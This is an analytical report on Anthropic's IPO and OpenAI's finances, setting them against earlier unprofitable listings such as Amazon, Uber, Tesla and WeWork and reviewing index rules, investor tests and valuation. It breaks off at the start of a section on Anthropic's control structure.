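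This free credit paid for only part of Amazon's growth. In his 1997 shareholder letter, founder Jeff Bezos attributed the company's $125 million of cash and investments to its IPO and a $75 million loan (Amazon). Amazon raised about $1.9 billion more by selling bonds in 1999 and early 2000. It sold the last of them weeks before technology shares crashed, and might not have found buyers that summer.

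In January 2001 Amazon cut 1,300 jobs, about 15 percent of its staff. It also earned more from fees other merchants paid to sell on its site. It made its first full-year profit in 2003, after losing about $3 billion in total. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than four times that total, without adjusting for inflation.

Adjusted for share splits, Amazon's $18 offer price was 7.5 cents. The company's market value was $2.9 trillion in April 2026, according to Avantis Investors' *Beyond the Hype* (2026), or roughly $270 a share. Someone who bought at the offer price and held would have had about 3,600 times their money by then, a return of about 33 percent a year. The shares fell by more than 90 percent between late 1999 and September 2001, but even at the bottom the investment was worth nearly four times its original value.

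Much of that gain came from cloud computing, which investors could not have valued in 1997 because Amazon didn't open the service until 2006. It now supplies more than half of Amazon's operating profit. Ro (2026) notes in *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’* that companies often change their business models. This is a fair reason for caution about any ten-year forecast, but some companies changed their models and still failed.

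Anthropic's timing is the opposite of Amazon's, because it orders compute long before it knows how much customers will buy. Broadcom lets Anthropic defer some payments but charges interest, whereas Amazon's suppliers let it pay later without interest.

### Uber: subsidies ended when rivals withdrew

Uber's revenue grew 42 percent in 2018 to $11.3 billion, but it had an operating loss of $3 billion. It went public in May 2019 at $45 a share and raised $8.1 billion. It had already raised $13.7 billion from venture investors, according to PitchBook. In its first quarterly results as a public company, Uber reported a loss of $1.01 billion, according to Fortune (2019).

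Much of the loss came from discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers, which Uber offered to keep them from switching to competitors. Customers spent $49.8 billion on rides and meals through Uber in 2018, according to Statista's *Uber's Operating Losses Piled Up to $12 Billion Since 2014*, and nearly $40 billion of it went to drivers and restaurants. If Uber had kept another 6 cents of each dollar that customers spent, it would have had no operating loss.

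Competition prevented Uber from keeping those 6 cents, so it left the markets where competing cost the most. It sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016 and its Southeast Asian business to Grab in 2018, in both cases for a stake in the competitor. In the United States its main competitor was Lyft, which also listed in 2019 and had shareholders who wanted profits. Both companies cut discounts and raised fares.

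During the pandemic, Uber's rides then fell sharply, and in April 2020 they were about 80 percent below the level of a year earlier. But Uber paid drivers only for the trips they made, and the drivers owned the cars, which limited its costs. It also cut about a quarter of its staff and sold its self-driving unit. Food delivery replaced much of the lost business. Revenue from food delivery had already grown 149 percent in 2018, to $1.5 billion, according to a Bloomberg report in Auto Finance News.

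Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023. Its operating losses up to then totaled about $31 billion, based on Statista's figure of $12 billion for the years before 2019 and Uber's results for 2019 to 2022. Stock-based pay was a large part of those losses. Uber reported $4.6 billion of stock-based pay for 2019, more than half of that year's net loss, mostly because the IPO triggered awards that staff had earned earlier.

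Uber's business recovered, but investors who bought at the IPO price of $45 did worse than those who owned an index fund. The shares fell by about a third in their first five months. At the end of 2024 they stood at about $60, a gain of a third from the IPO price, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies had doubled.

OpenAI is also spending heavily to win customers from a competitor, but the gap between its revenue and costs is much wider than Uber's was. OpenAI would have had to raise prices by 135 percent without losing any customers to break even in the third quarter. Its competitors are less likely to withdraw than Uber's were, because Google and Meta can subsidize low prices with advertising profits, and Chinese developers give models away.

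### Tesla: investors paid for the factories

Tesla went public in June 2010 at $17 a share. In 2009 it had sold $112 million of electric cars and related products and lost $56 million. It wanted to make a cheaper car in large numbers, which meant paying for a factory, tools and workers long before it sold the first one.

Tesla borrowed $465 million from the US government and sold shares or convertible bonds in most of the following years. Selling shares or convertibles works well while the share price is high. A company worth $10 billion that needs $2 billion has to give new investors a sixth of its shares, but if investors value it at $100 billion, it gives up only about 2 percent. Tesla's growth kept investors confident, which let it raise money cheaply to grow further.

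Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, later said that the company came within about a month of bankruptcy while it was struggling to mass-produce its Model 3. Tesla had lost about $6 billion in total by the end of 2019. It made its first full-year profit, $721 million, in 2020, as the Model 3 sold in large numbers and a new factory in Shanghai expanded. It would have made a loss that year without the $1.6 billion it earned by selling emissions credits to other carmakers. It also raised about $12 billion from three share sales in 2020.

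Tesla shares bought at the IPO were worth about ten times their original price at a low in June 2019, and more than 350 times by the end of 2024. Most of the gain came after nine years of losses. Avantis Investors noted that index funds tracking the S&P 500 missed much of it, because the index required a record of profits and did not add Tesla until 2020.

Like Tesla, Anthropic can raise money cheaply, as its IPO showed. But Tesla used its money to build factories that would make cars for many years, and the Model 3 has been on sale since 2017. Anthropic, by contrast, has to replace its models about twice a year.

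### WeWork: long leases and short contracts

WeWork leased office buildings, divided them into smaller spaces, and rented those to companies and individuals. In 2018 its revenue doubled to $1.8 billion, and it lost $1.9 billion. It published a prospectus in August 2019, seven months after private investors valued it at $47 billion.

WeWork's prospectus showed $47.2 billion of future payments on leases that typically ran for 15 years. Customers had committed to pay WeWork only $4.0 billion, and most of them could leave within two years. In a recession, WeWork would lose tenants but still owe the rent.

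WeWork argued that its established buildings were profitable and that its losses came from opening new ones. In a 2018 bond offering, it turned the previous year's loss of $933 million into an adjusted profit of $233 million, partly by leaving out the costs of marketing and expansion. Amodei makes the same kind of argument when he says that each AI model is profitable. In both cases, investors need to know whether the older buildings or models would still earn as much if the company stopped adding new ones.

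The founder's control of WeWork and his business dealings with it also alarmed investors. The company withdrew its prospectus on September 30, 2019, and its largest investor, SoftBank, rescued it at a valuation of about $8 billion. The pandemic emptied its offices a few months later. WeWork lost more than $10 billion from 2019 to 2022 and filed for bankruptcy in November 2023.

WeWork's planned 2019 IPO never happened. The company reached the stock market in October 2021 by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises cash to buy a private business. Investors who paid the standard $10 a share and held on lost everything. Other SPAC deals of that time also did badly. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has compiled the standard statistics on US IPOs. In *Initial Public Offerings* (2025), he found that investors in the 198 companies that listed through SPACs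 in 2021 had lost an average of 73 percent by the end of 2023, while the US market rose 7 percent.

Anthropic's obligations look similar in size to WeWork's, relative to revenue. WeWork owed about 15 years of revenue at its 2019 rate, and Anthropic owes about 13 years at its third-quarter rate. WeWork had 8 cents of contracted revenue for each dollar it owed, while Anthropic has 1.5 cents, or a little over 2 cents excluding the third of its commitments that it may never have to pay.

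Anthropic seems safer than WeWork for two reasons. WeWork kept only about 20 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running its open buildings, while Anthropic kept 42 cents in the third quarter after paying for all its compute, including research. WeWork also had to lease more space for nearly every new customer, whereas Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute has more than doubled since late 2025, despite the dip in the third quarter, so its revenue can grow faster than its costs.

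### Fiber-optic networks: the demand came too late

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid huge amounts of fiber-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to keep growing very fast. Executives often repeated the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T, found that it was roughly doubling each year. At that rate, traffic would grow eightfold in three years, compared with nearly 2,000-fold at the rate executives cited.

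Better equipment at the ends of the cable also let each fiber carry far more data, which made the glut worse. By most estimates, telecom companies were using only a few percent of the fiber in US long-distance networks in 2002, and prices had collapsed.

Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, listed in August 1998 at $19 a share, three months after its first Atlantic cable opened. Its revenue that year was about $420 million, and at its peak investors valued it at $47 billion. It swapped capacity with other network owners, and both sides could report sales although no outside customer had paid. It never made enough money to cover its debts.

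In January 2002 Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy, owing $12.4 billion. A Singaporean company bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized business for $250 million, and the old shareholders got nothing.

Level 3, another cable builder, survived but lost money every year from 1999 to 2013. Internet traffic kept growing, and video eventually filled much of the cable. The forecasters had been right that the world would need it, but by then many of the original investors had lost their money.

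AI companies could make the same mistake about timing. In their favor, Anthropic has been buying extra compute at high prices instead of leaving chips idle. But a mistake would be more expensive for them. Fiber lasts for decades, so whoever bought Global Crossing's cables cheaply in 2002 could still use them when the traffic came. AI chips that sat idle for five years would be far behind the newest ones, and a five-year lease on them would have ended.

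### How unprofitable IPOs have usually done

Famous cases are a poor guide to the odds, since people remember Amazon and forget most of the companies that went public around the same time. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) covers 3,365 US technology IPOs from 1980 to 2025, and 53 percent of the companies had lost money in the year before they listed. That share was 9 percent in 1980, 86 percent in 1999 and 74 percent in 2025, so losing money has become normal for a technology company going public.

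The table shows how investors did if they bought at the end of the first day of trading and held for three years. Ritter's figures combine several samples, which end in 2023.

| Companies | Number of IPOs | Average return over three years | Compared with the US market |
|---|---|---|---|
| All profitable | 5,307 | 34.0% | −12.7 points |
| All unprofitable | 3,874 | −0.6% | −30.5 points |
| Unprofitable, sales below $100 million | 2,863 | −10.2% | −40.5 points |
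| Unprofitable, sales above $100 million | 1,011 | 26.6% | −2.3 points |
| Profitable, sales above $100 million | 3,002 | 40.3% | −3.0 points |
| Unprofitable technology companies, sales above $100 million, without 1999 and 2000 | 417 | 41.2% | +11.1 points |
| All companies that listed in 1999 and 2000 | 856 | −53.1% | −31.8 points |

Losses alone were not a strong warning. Unprofitable companies did badly on average mostly because many of them were tiny. Companies with sales above $100 million in today's money did about as well against the market whether or not they were profitable. Anthropic and OpenAI have far higher sales than that.

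The 417 large unprofitable technology companies are the most encouraging comparison for Anthropic, but the sample leaves out the two years when investors were most excited about a new technology. Leaving them out makes sense for an investor who thinks 2026 is an ordinary year, but the last row is more relevant for one who thinks it resembles 1999.

Returns also varied widely. Among 3,876 IPOs from 1975 to 2020 with sales of at least $100 million, 48 percent had lost money for investors after five years, and more than a quarter had lost over half their value. Only 39, or 1 percent, had gained more than 1,000 percent. Across all 8,883 IPOs of those years, 60 percent lost money for investors, but a few very large winners raised the average five-year gain to 39.6 percent.

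Even successful companies could take a long time to beat the market. Ritter said in Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026) that Apple trailed the market for its first 22 years as a public company. He added that nearly all the gains at companies such as Google and Nvidia came in the years after the IPO, so investors did not have to buy on the first day to profit.

Ritter's data reduce but do not remove the bias toward survivors. He counts failed companies until they leave the exchange, but his sample excludes companies that never listed and those that listed through SPAC mergers. It therefore omits WeWork, which withdrew its planned IPO and later listed through a SPAC merger.

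Returns also depend on the price investors pay. Technology IPOs outside 1999 and 2000 beat the market by 25.8 percentage points over three years for investors who bought at the offer price, but trailed it by 5.1 points for those who bought at the first day's close. Most individual investors cannot get many shares at the offer price. Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day, compared with an average of 31 percent for technology IPOs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*, estimated that Anthropic and its selling shareholders would have raised roughly $20 billion more at the closing price, including on shares sold privately and through the banks' option.

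### Companies listed at very high prices

A high price relative to sales has been a clearer warning of poor returns than a loss. Ritter told Shao (2026), in *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side*, that only 14 of 4,110 IPOs between 1980 and 2024 sold at more than 40 times the past year's sales. The 4,110 are only the larger IPOs in his data, according to Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026). Shares in the 14 rose an average of 35.4 percent on their first day, but over the next three years 12 of them trailed the market, and the group trailed it by an average of 15.4 percent.

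Fourteen companies is a small sample, and most large IPOs trail the market anyway. A Reuters analysis carried by Daily Sabah looked at the 50 highest-valued IPOs of the five years to May 2026 and found that an S&P 500 fund would have done better about three-quarters of the time. At that rate, a random group of 14 large IPOs would have a more than one-in-four chance of including at least 12 that trailed the market.

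It is also unclear whether Anthropic belongs in this group. The usual figure of more than 40 times sales uses the fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Ritter's tables normally count only existing shares, although he notes that this understates the value of companies with many staff options. By that count, Anthropic listed at about 32 times its past year's sales of $35.3 billion. The multiple passed 40 when the shares rose above $105, and buyers in early December paid about 46 times sales.

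Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* has harsher figures that are probably more relevant to those later buyers. It appears to sort companies by their price at the end of the first day. Those above 40 times sales lost 44.8 percent over the next three years and trailed the market by 58.5 percentage points. This method selects the shares that had just jumped most, which rose 93.6 percent on average on their first day. Anthropic's first-day rise was much smaller, so its buyers have some reason to expect a better result.

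The largest recent technology listings did not do much better. *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* (Phillips, 2026) compares Facebook, Alibaba, Uber, Snowflake, Rivian and Arm. Six months after listing, all but Arm were below their first-day close, and three lost more than half their value within a year. Facebook later became one of the most valuable companies in the world, so a bad first year is weak evidence about the business.

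### How Anthropic and OpenAI compare

The figures for earlier companies describe them around the time they listed, unless the table gives another date.

| Company | Sales growth | Share of sales left after direct costs | Fixed obligations | How quickly its assets lose value | Need for new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31-fold in 1996 | 22% | Debt of about nine months' sales in 2000 | Warehouses last for many years | High until about 2001 |
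| Uber | 42% in 2018 | About 50% | Debt of about seven months' sales | Drivers own most of the cars | High until about 2022 |
| Tesla | More than sevenfold in 2009 | 9% | Debt of about six months' sales in 2019 | Factories last for many years | High until 2020 |
| WeWork | Doubled in 2018 | About 20% | Leases worth 15 years' sales | Buildings last for decades | Constant |
| Global Crossing | From almost nothing in 1998 | High on each extra sale | Debt of more than three years' sales in 2002 | Cable lasts for decades, its electronics for a few years | Constant |
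| Anthropic | Twelvefold in the year to September 2026 | At least 42% | Commitments worth 13 years' sales | Models sell for months, chips last about five years | Low now, higher from late 2027 if growth stalls |
| OpenAI | Expected to almost triple in 2026, but flat in the fall | About 30% in late 2025 | Plans worth about 12 years' sales, not all binding | Models sell for months, chips last about five years | High |

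Anthropic has a better margin than most of these companies had, and it already generates cash from its operations, unlike Amazon, Tesla and Uber when they listed. OpenAI is closer to the usual pattern of a company that depends on further funding from investors.

No earlier company combined growth as fast as Anthropic's with commitments as large and products that sell for such a short time. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. Amazon's took nine years, from late 2002 to late 2011, to rise by the same amount. The historical averages are less useful here because almost none of the companies in Ritter's data were growing this fast at this size.

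Anthropic's commitments have so far grown about as fast as its sales. Fast growth would protect the company if its commitments stopped rising, because doubling its sales would then halve them relative to sales.

A slowdown is more dangerous for frontier AI companies than it was for the older companies because models go out of date quickly. Amazon could cut staff in 2001 and keep selling the same books from the same warehouses. If Anthropic cut its research, it would still have to pay most of its compute bills, and its model might be outdated within a few months.

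## What do investors want before they treat an AI company as a mature one?

Investors waited six years after Amazon's IPO, and ten after Tesla's, for a full year of profit. They value a mature company for profits it already earns and will probably keep earning. Before a company is mature, the law requires it to publish its accounts, index operators decide which funds must buy its shares, and investors apply their own tests.

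### What the law requires

US securities law requires listed companies to publish accurate accounts on a fixed timetable, but not to make a profit. Smaller companies can disclose less for up to five years after listing if they register as "emerging growth companies." Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) leaves the box for that status unchecked, and the company's revenue is far too high to qualify.

The SEC's standard timetable for a newly listed company with Anthropic's calendar is:

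- **By March 31, 2027:** the annual report for 2026, with the first audited figures for any part of that year.
- **By mid-May 2027:** the first quarterly report. Auditors review quarterly accounts but do not fully audit them.
- **Early 2028:** with the report on 2027, management's first assessment of internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. The auditor has to give an opinion on them too.

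Shareholders will therefore have owned Anthropic for about 15 months before an auditor reports on its controls. That is a long wait because the company's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and its billing and accounting staff have had to keep up.

Accounting standards also require a company to report how much revenue comes from any customer that supplies 10 percent or more, but not to name the customer. SpaceX could therefore report that one customer supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue without saying who the customer was. A listed company must file its most important contracts, though it can black out some confidential terms. It normally has four business days to announce that it has signed or ended one, so investors would hear quickly if Anthropic gave up a major compute contract.

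OpenAI has none of these duties while it stays private. It will have to publish its prospectus at least 15 days before its roadshow begins. Anthropic published its prospectus exactly 15 days before its own roadshow.

### What the stock indexes require

An index fund buys every company in an index, whatever the price, so the rules of the main indexes determine when a newly listed company gains a large group of automatic buyers. Nasdaq (2026) relaxed the rules of its Nasdaq-100 index from May 1, 2026, but on June 4 S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected proposals to shorten the S&P 500's waiting period for very large companies from twelve months to six and to exempt them from its profit test and its minimum for tradable shares.

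| Condition | S&P 500 | Nasdaq-100 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since listing | 12 months | 15 trading days if the company would rank among the index's 40 largest, otherwise three full months | Listed November 19, 2026 |
| Profit | Positive net income in the latest quarter and over the last four combined | No test | Net loss of $104 billion, January–September 2026 |
| Tradable shares | At least 10% | No minimum since May, but a low number reduces the company's weight | 8.4% sold in the IPO, or about 10.8% with the shares staff could sell at once |
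| Type of company | Based in the US, on a major US exchange | Nasdaq-listed and not financial | Meets both |

Nasdaq changed its rules so that its index would reflect the market sooner after a very large IPO (Veiga, *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking 'MegaCap' IPOs*, 2026), and Anthropic is benefiting from the change. Nasdaq ranks a new company at the end of its seventh trading day, which for Anthropic was November 30. Anthropic was easily big enough, since by December 3 it was worth $1.58 trillion, just behind Meta (MarketWatch, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026).

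Anthropic's fifteenth trading day falls on December 10. The rules merge such additions with the index's yearly reshuffle when both fall in the same month, so Anthropic will join on December 21. If it had listed one day later, it would have missed the November 30 cutoff and had to wait until at least December 29.

Anthropic cannot join the S&P 500 before November 2027. By then the losses from January to September 2026 will have dropped out of the four-quarter total, but the last quarter of 2026 will still count. If the convertible notes caused another large paper loss in that quarter, Anthropic would probably have to wait until early 2028, when it could report a profit for 2027.

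### How much index funds will buy

More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the Nasdaq-100, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). They will buy less Anthropic stock than its full size would imply, because Nasdaq counts at most three times a company's tradable shares when it sets the company's weight. Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold about 1.13 billion shares in the IPO, so on that basis Nasdaq counts about 3.4 billion shares, a quarter of the company's total.

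Estimates of these purchases differ by a factor of two. 中财网's *Anthropic纳入纳指100 被动买入或远不及预期* (2026) gives an initial weight of about 0.8 percent, or roughly $6 billion on $800 billion. JPMorgan expects $12.7 billion, according to 金融界's *Anthropic将于12月纳入纳指100，或吸引127亿美元资金* (2026). The bank may have counted more shares as tradable. Adding the shares that staff could sell on the first day and the batch due for release on December 15 would raise Anthropic's weight by more than half.

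Reuters reported a much larger figure from Intropic, a London firm that analyzes index changes. Intropic estimated that index funds could buy up to 30 percent of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. If that means 30 percent of the shares sold in the IPO, it is about 340 million shares, worth $41 billion at the December 3 price of $121. It cannot mean 30 percent of the whole company, because that would be 4 billion shares, more than twice the number that holders will be free to sell by the end of the year.

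Nasdaq-100 funds would supply only a small part of that, since their $6 billion to $12.7 billion would buy 4 to 9 percent of the IPO shares. The rest would have to come from funds that follow broader indexes. A fund that tracks the whole US market holds roughly the same fraction of every company's tradable shares. If such funds together held a fifth of the tradable shares of US companies, they would need a fifth of Anthropic's, which would bring the total close to Intropic's ceiling.

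S&P has also eased the rules for some of these broader indexes. Since June 8, a company with less than 10 percent of its shares tradable can join S&P's total-market indexes if the tradable shares are worth at least a tenth as much as the hundredth-largest company. Anthropic's tradable shares were worth about $100 billion at the end of its first day, so it would have met this test unless the hundredth-largest US company were worth more than about $1 trillion.

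Parekh compared index funds to geese force-fed for foie gras, because the funds must buy shares regardless of price. Some respondents to Nasdaq's consultation had made a similar objection. According to Nasdaq's summary, they worried that a short wait would give the market less time to find a fair price and could send index funds' money into unproven or overvalued shares.

The critics are right that these purchases aren't evidence of a business's quality. They are also a weak reason to expect the share price to rise, because traders know the date in advance and can buy first. SpaceX fell nearly 7 percent on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100 in July, according to อินโฟเควสท์'s *หุ้น Anthropic จ่อเข้า Nasdaq 100 วันที่ 21 ธ.ค. นี้* (2026), a Thai news report. Insiders will also be free to sell more than 300 million Anthropic shares from December 15, at least three times as many as Nasdaq-100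 funds are likely to need.

### The tests investors apply themselves

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told Morningstar that he hoped it would include audited earnings, gross margin, cash flow, the share of revenue from the largest customers, and the amount of usage under contract. PitchBook also wanted a credible plan for using several suppliers of compute after 2029.

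Peterson (2026), of 22V Research, wrote in September that most investors wanted to know the average price Anthropic receives per million tokens. A low price would be good news because it would have less room to fall. He also wanted to see training costs flatten and take a smaller share of spending as sales grew.

Peterson's forecast shows why the price matters so much. He assumed that Anthropic ran 2 gigawatts of computing in 2026, used it 60 percent of the time, and sold half of the output at $1.75 per million tokens. That gave revenue of $45 billion. With 7 gigawatts and a price of $1.00, he got more than $200 billion. The added capacity and lower price alone would give only $90 billion, so he also assumed that new chips would produce more than twice as many tokens per watt.

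Anthropic answered several of the analysts' questions in its prospectus but did not give the price per token. David Miller of Catalyst Funds told Reuters that investors have become "more selective about what they will pay" for AI growth.

The checklist below turns investors' usual demands into tests an outsider can check. The profit test is S&P's, and the credit test uses the rating firms' scales. The other thresholds are illustrative, and a stricter investor could reasonably raise them. Microsoft's figures are for its financial year to June 2025 unless the table gives another date.

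| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net profit in the latest quarter and over the last four combined | No. Net loss of $104 billion, January–September 2026 | No. Operating loss of $13.5 billion, July–September 2026; net result missing | Yes. Net profit of $101.8 billion |
| Gross margin that moves by less than five points in two years | Probably not. Share of revenue left after all compute was 29%, 52% and 42% in the first three quarters of 2026; gross margin by quarter missing | Unknown. About 30% in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate | Yes. 69%, against 70% a year earlier |
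| Positive free cash flow over a year, after equipment and lease payments | Partly. $6.6 billion from operations, January–September 2026; equipment cost $482 million in the first half, later figure missing | No. Expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 | Yes. $71.6 billion, before repayments on some leases |
| Revenue forecasts met four quarters in a row | Too early. First results as a listed company due by March 2027 | No. Run rate in November 2026 nearly 20% below its internal outlook | Yes. Usually within or above its published range |
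| At least six months' sales under contract | No. 75 days' sales, September 2026 | Missing | Yes. About 16 months' sales |
| Fixed bills for the next year below half of current annual sales | No. $70.7 billion due by September 2027, against sales of $68 billion a year | Missing | Probably. Equipment took 47% of cash from operations; fixed bills missing |
| Investment-grade credit rating | No public rating known, December 2026 | No public rating known, December 2026 | Yes. The highest grade from both S&P and Moody's |

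Neither AI company clearly passes any test, but Anthropic is closer. Strong results in 2027 could give it four profitable quarters, a year of positive free cash flow and a short record of meeting forecasts. It would struggle to reduce its fixed costs to half of its revenue. Its compute commitments average $117 billion a year from October 2027, so it would need about $234 billion in annual revenue.

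Rolfes thought Anthropic needed a gross margin of about 70 percent, higher than the checklist requires and close to Microsoft's, to survive its commitments. That target is questionable because investors can predict profits from a stable margin even if it is low. Walmart keeps only about 25 cents of each dollar after paying for its goods, but investors have treated it as a mature company for decades because that share hardly changes.

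A company also cannot easily improve on every test at once. Anthropic can put more revenue under contract by offering discounts, but that lowers its margin. It can lower its computing costs by signing long contracts, but then it has less spending it can cut, because its expensive short-term compute is the easiest part of its bill to cancel.

Contracted revenue is reliable only if the customers can pay. Microsoft's contracted revenue reached $625 billion in December 2025, but about 45 percent of it came from OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would lose much of the evidence that puts it ahead on this test.

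### Credit ratings

Rating firms such as S&P and Moody's judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. An investment-grade rating is BBB− or better from S&P and Baa3 or better from Moody's. Many insurers and pension funds limit how much lower-rated debt they hold, so a company with an investment-grade rating can borrow from more lenders and at lower interest rates. Apollo and Blackstone arranged $36 billion of debt for Google chips that Anthropic will use. On that amount, a rate two percentage points lower would save $720 million a year.

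Credit rating agencies look for steady income and usually count long leases as debt. Anthropic's best argument for a good rating is its cash, about $250 billion after the IPO, which is more than its $161 billion of Broadcom chip leases. But its total commitments equal 13 years of sales, and most customers can cut their spending at short notice.

Lenders in the $36 billion deal wanted Broadcom's guarantee, so they were apparently unwilling to rely on Anthropic's promise to pay rent. Anthropic would also pay 9 percent on any rent it deferred to Broadcom, about four points more than the US government pays on ten-year bonds. An investment-grade company normally pays one or two points more than the government. The 9 percent rate is weaker evidence, since Broadcom may have set it high to discourage Anthropic from paying late.

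### How valuation changes with age

Investors value a young company as a multiple of its sales because it has no profits to multiply. When it has steady profits, they switch to a multiple of earnings. Later they also look at the cash it returns to them through dividends and share buybacks. The two multiples are connected:

price-to-sales ratio = net profit margin × price-to-earnings ratio

With a 25 percent margin and 25 times earnings, the ratio is 6.25, as in the earlier estimate for a mature Anthropic. Suppose Larch, the patent translator, went through all three stages:

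| Stage | Sales | Net profit | What investors pay | Value | Multiple of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | $10 million | −$3.5 million | 20 times sales | $200 million | 20 |
| Newly profitable | $50 million | $5 million | 60 times earnings | $300 million | 6 |
| Mature | $100 million | $20 million | 20 times earnings | $400 million | 4 |

Larch's sales grow tenfold, but its value only doubles, because early buyers had already paid for most of the growth. In the last stage, Larch no longer needs all its profit to grow. If it pays shareholders $12 million a year, or 3 percent of its value, and profits grow 7 percent a year, an investor earns about 10 percent a year without anyone paying a higher multiple.

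Earnings multiples can mislead in the middle stage. A company that has just reached a profit of 1 percent of sales may trade at 1,000 times earnings, a multiple that is almost useless for judging its value. Analysts therefore use forecast earnings for two or three years ahead, which makes the valuation depend on how accurate the forecast is.

Anthropic is still in the first stage. Buyers in early December paid about 46 times its sales over the past year. Even if it already kept 25 percent of sales as profit, the price would be about 184 times earnings. At the end of June 2025, Microsoft traded at about 13 times sales and 36 times earnings. It paid about $24 billion in dividends that year, but it didn't pay its first dividend until 2003, 17 years after its IPO.

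### How OpenAI is preparing

When OpenAI announced its confidential filing on June 8, it said the step "gives us the option to go public sooner if that ends up being best." In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that run-rate revenue had already risen 35 percent that quarter and business revenue 50 percent, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). She told them not to worry if Anthropic listed first. In September, chief executive Sam Altman said 2026 would be a bad time to list.

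Total revenue then stopped growing in October and November. Forecasts based on August's growth rate would have been far too high, which helps explain why investors want to see a company meet its forecasts for several quarters before trusting them.

On December 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent staff a memo about life as a public company. He wrote that OpenAI should welcome pressure that makes it run its business with more discipline, but push back when that pressure interferes with its mission, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account, describes the main instructions:

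- Weekly users will no longer be the most important measure of success. "Time-discounted revenue" will replace them.
- Staff should consider how a project will affect revenue before they go ahead with it.
- Most projects should aim for results within a shorter period, such as six months, because two years is a very long time in AI.
- OpenAI will still make long-term investments, for example in using AI to develop drugs. Its most consistent investment will be in keeping its general reasoning model at the frontier.

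The change makes sense for a company that needs to cover its costs. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million pay for a subscription, so eleven out of twelve bring in no revenue except from advertising. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company still plans to add users.

Time-discounted revenue is what a project's expected future sales are worth today, calculated like the discounted cash flows in a share valuation. Suppose OpenAI must choose between a product that would bring in $100 million in six months and one that would bring in $150 million in two years. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, they are worth $95 million and $124 million today, so OpenAI should choose the slower one. At 50 percent, they are worth $82 million and $67 million, so it should choose the quicker one. The two are worth the same at about 31 percent. OpenAI has not published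 its rate, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly the new measure favors quick projects.

The measure also leaves out costs. A contract that brings in $100 million counts the same whether it costs $40 million or $140 million to serve. Brockman answers that efficiency drives revenue, since a company that uses its compute better has more to sell. That is true while compute is scarce, but a team judged on revenue can still win sales with deep discounts, as OpenAI did with Replit. For a company that expects to burn $45 billion this year, revenue minus the cost of the compute needed to earn it would be a better main measure. Meeting revenue targets would help OpenAI with only part of the checklist.

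### Whether quarterly discipline suits a research company

Research is the easiest cost to cut when a company is about to miss a target. US accounting rules generally require companies to count research as an expense immediately. If Larch put off $1 million of research in December, its loss for that year would shrink by $1 million, and customers would notice the weaker model only later. In a survey of 401 finance executives published in 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal found that about 80 percent would cut spending such as research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

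Going public can also damage research directly. In a 2015 paper, the economist Shai Bernstein compared US technology companies that completed their IPOs with others that filed for one but withdrew, often because the stock market fell. The companies that listed later produced patents of about 40 percent lower quality, measured by citations from later patents, and many of their best inventors left. But they also used their new money to hire other inventors and buy outside technology, so the total effect on innovation was less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI could face the same problem, since many of their researchers can now sell, or will soon be able to sell, shares worth millions of dollars.

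These findings come mostly from industries where research takes years to pay off, whereas frontier models pay off or fail much faster. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than about six months old, so a company that cut its model research to improve one quarter's results would probably see the damage within two or three quarters. Quarterly reports are therefore less dangerous for model research than for drug development. The risk is greater for work that may take years to earn anything, including new ways of building models, some safety research and OpenAI's drug projects. Brockman's six-month horizon allows exceptions, but such projects will have to compete with others expected to earn revenue within months.

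Public investors have also been willing to wait, as they were with Amazon and Tesla.

Demanding a profit every quarter would still be a mistake. Anthropic could have reduced its third-quarter loss by buying less short-term compute, but it would have had to turn away customers or slow its research. Judging results over four quarters would reduce the temptation to make such cuts, although S&P's rule also requires a profit in the latest quarter. Shareholders could judge research more fairly if companies reported what they spent on each generation of models alongside the revenue it brought in. Anthropic already publishes the share of revenue from recent models, but not what those models cost to develop.

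## Do unusual control structures and AI risks put investors off?

Shareholders who dislike how a company is run can normally vote for different directors, but Anthropic's public shareholders can't, because its founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes and an independent trust chooses most of the board. Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could cause catastrophic harm. Investors still bought the shares above the advertised price range, but that doesn't show whether they accepted the control structure and the risk willingly, paid less than they otherwise would have, or gave little thought to either.

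### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

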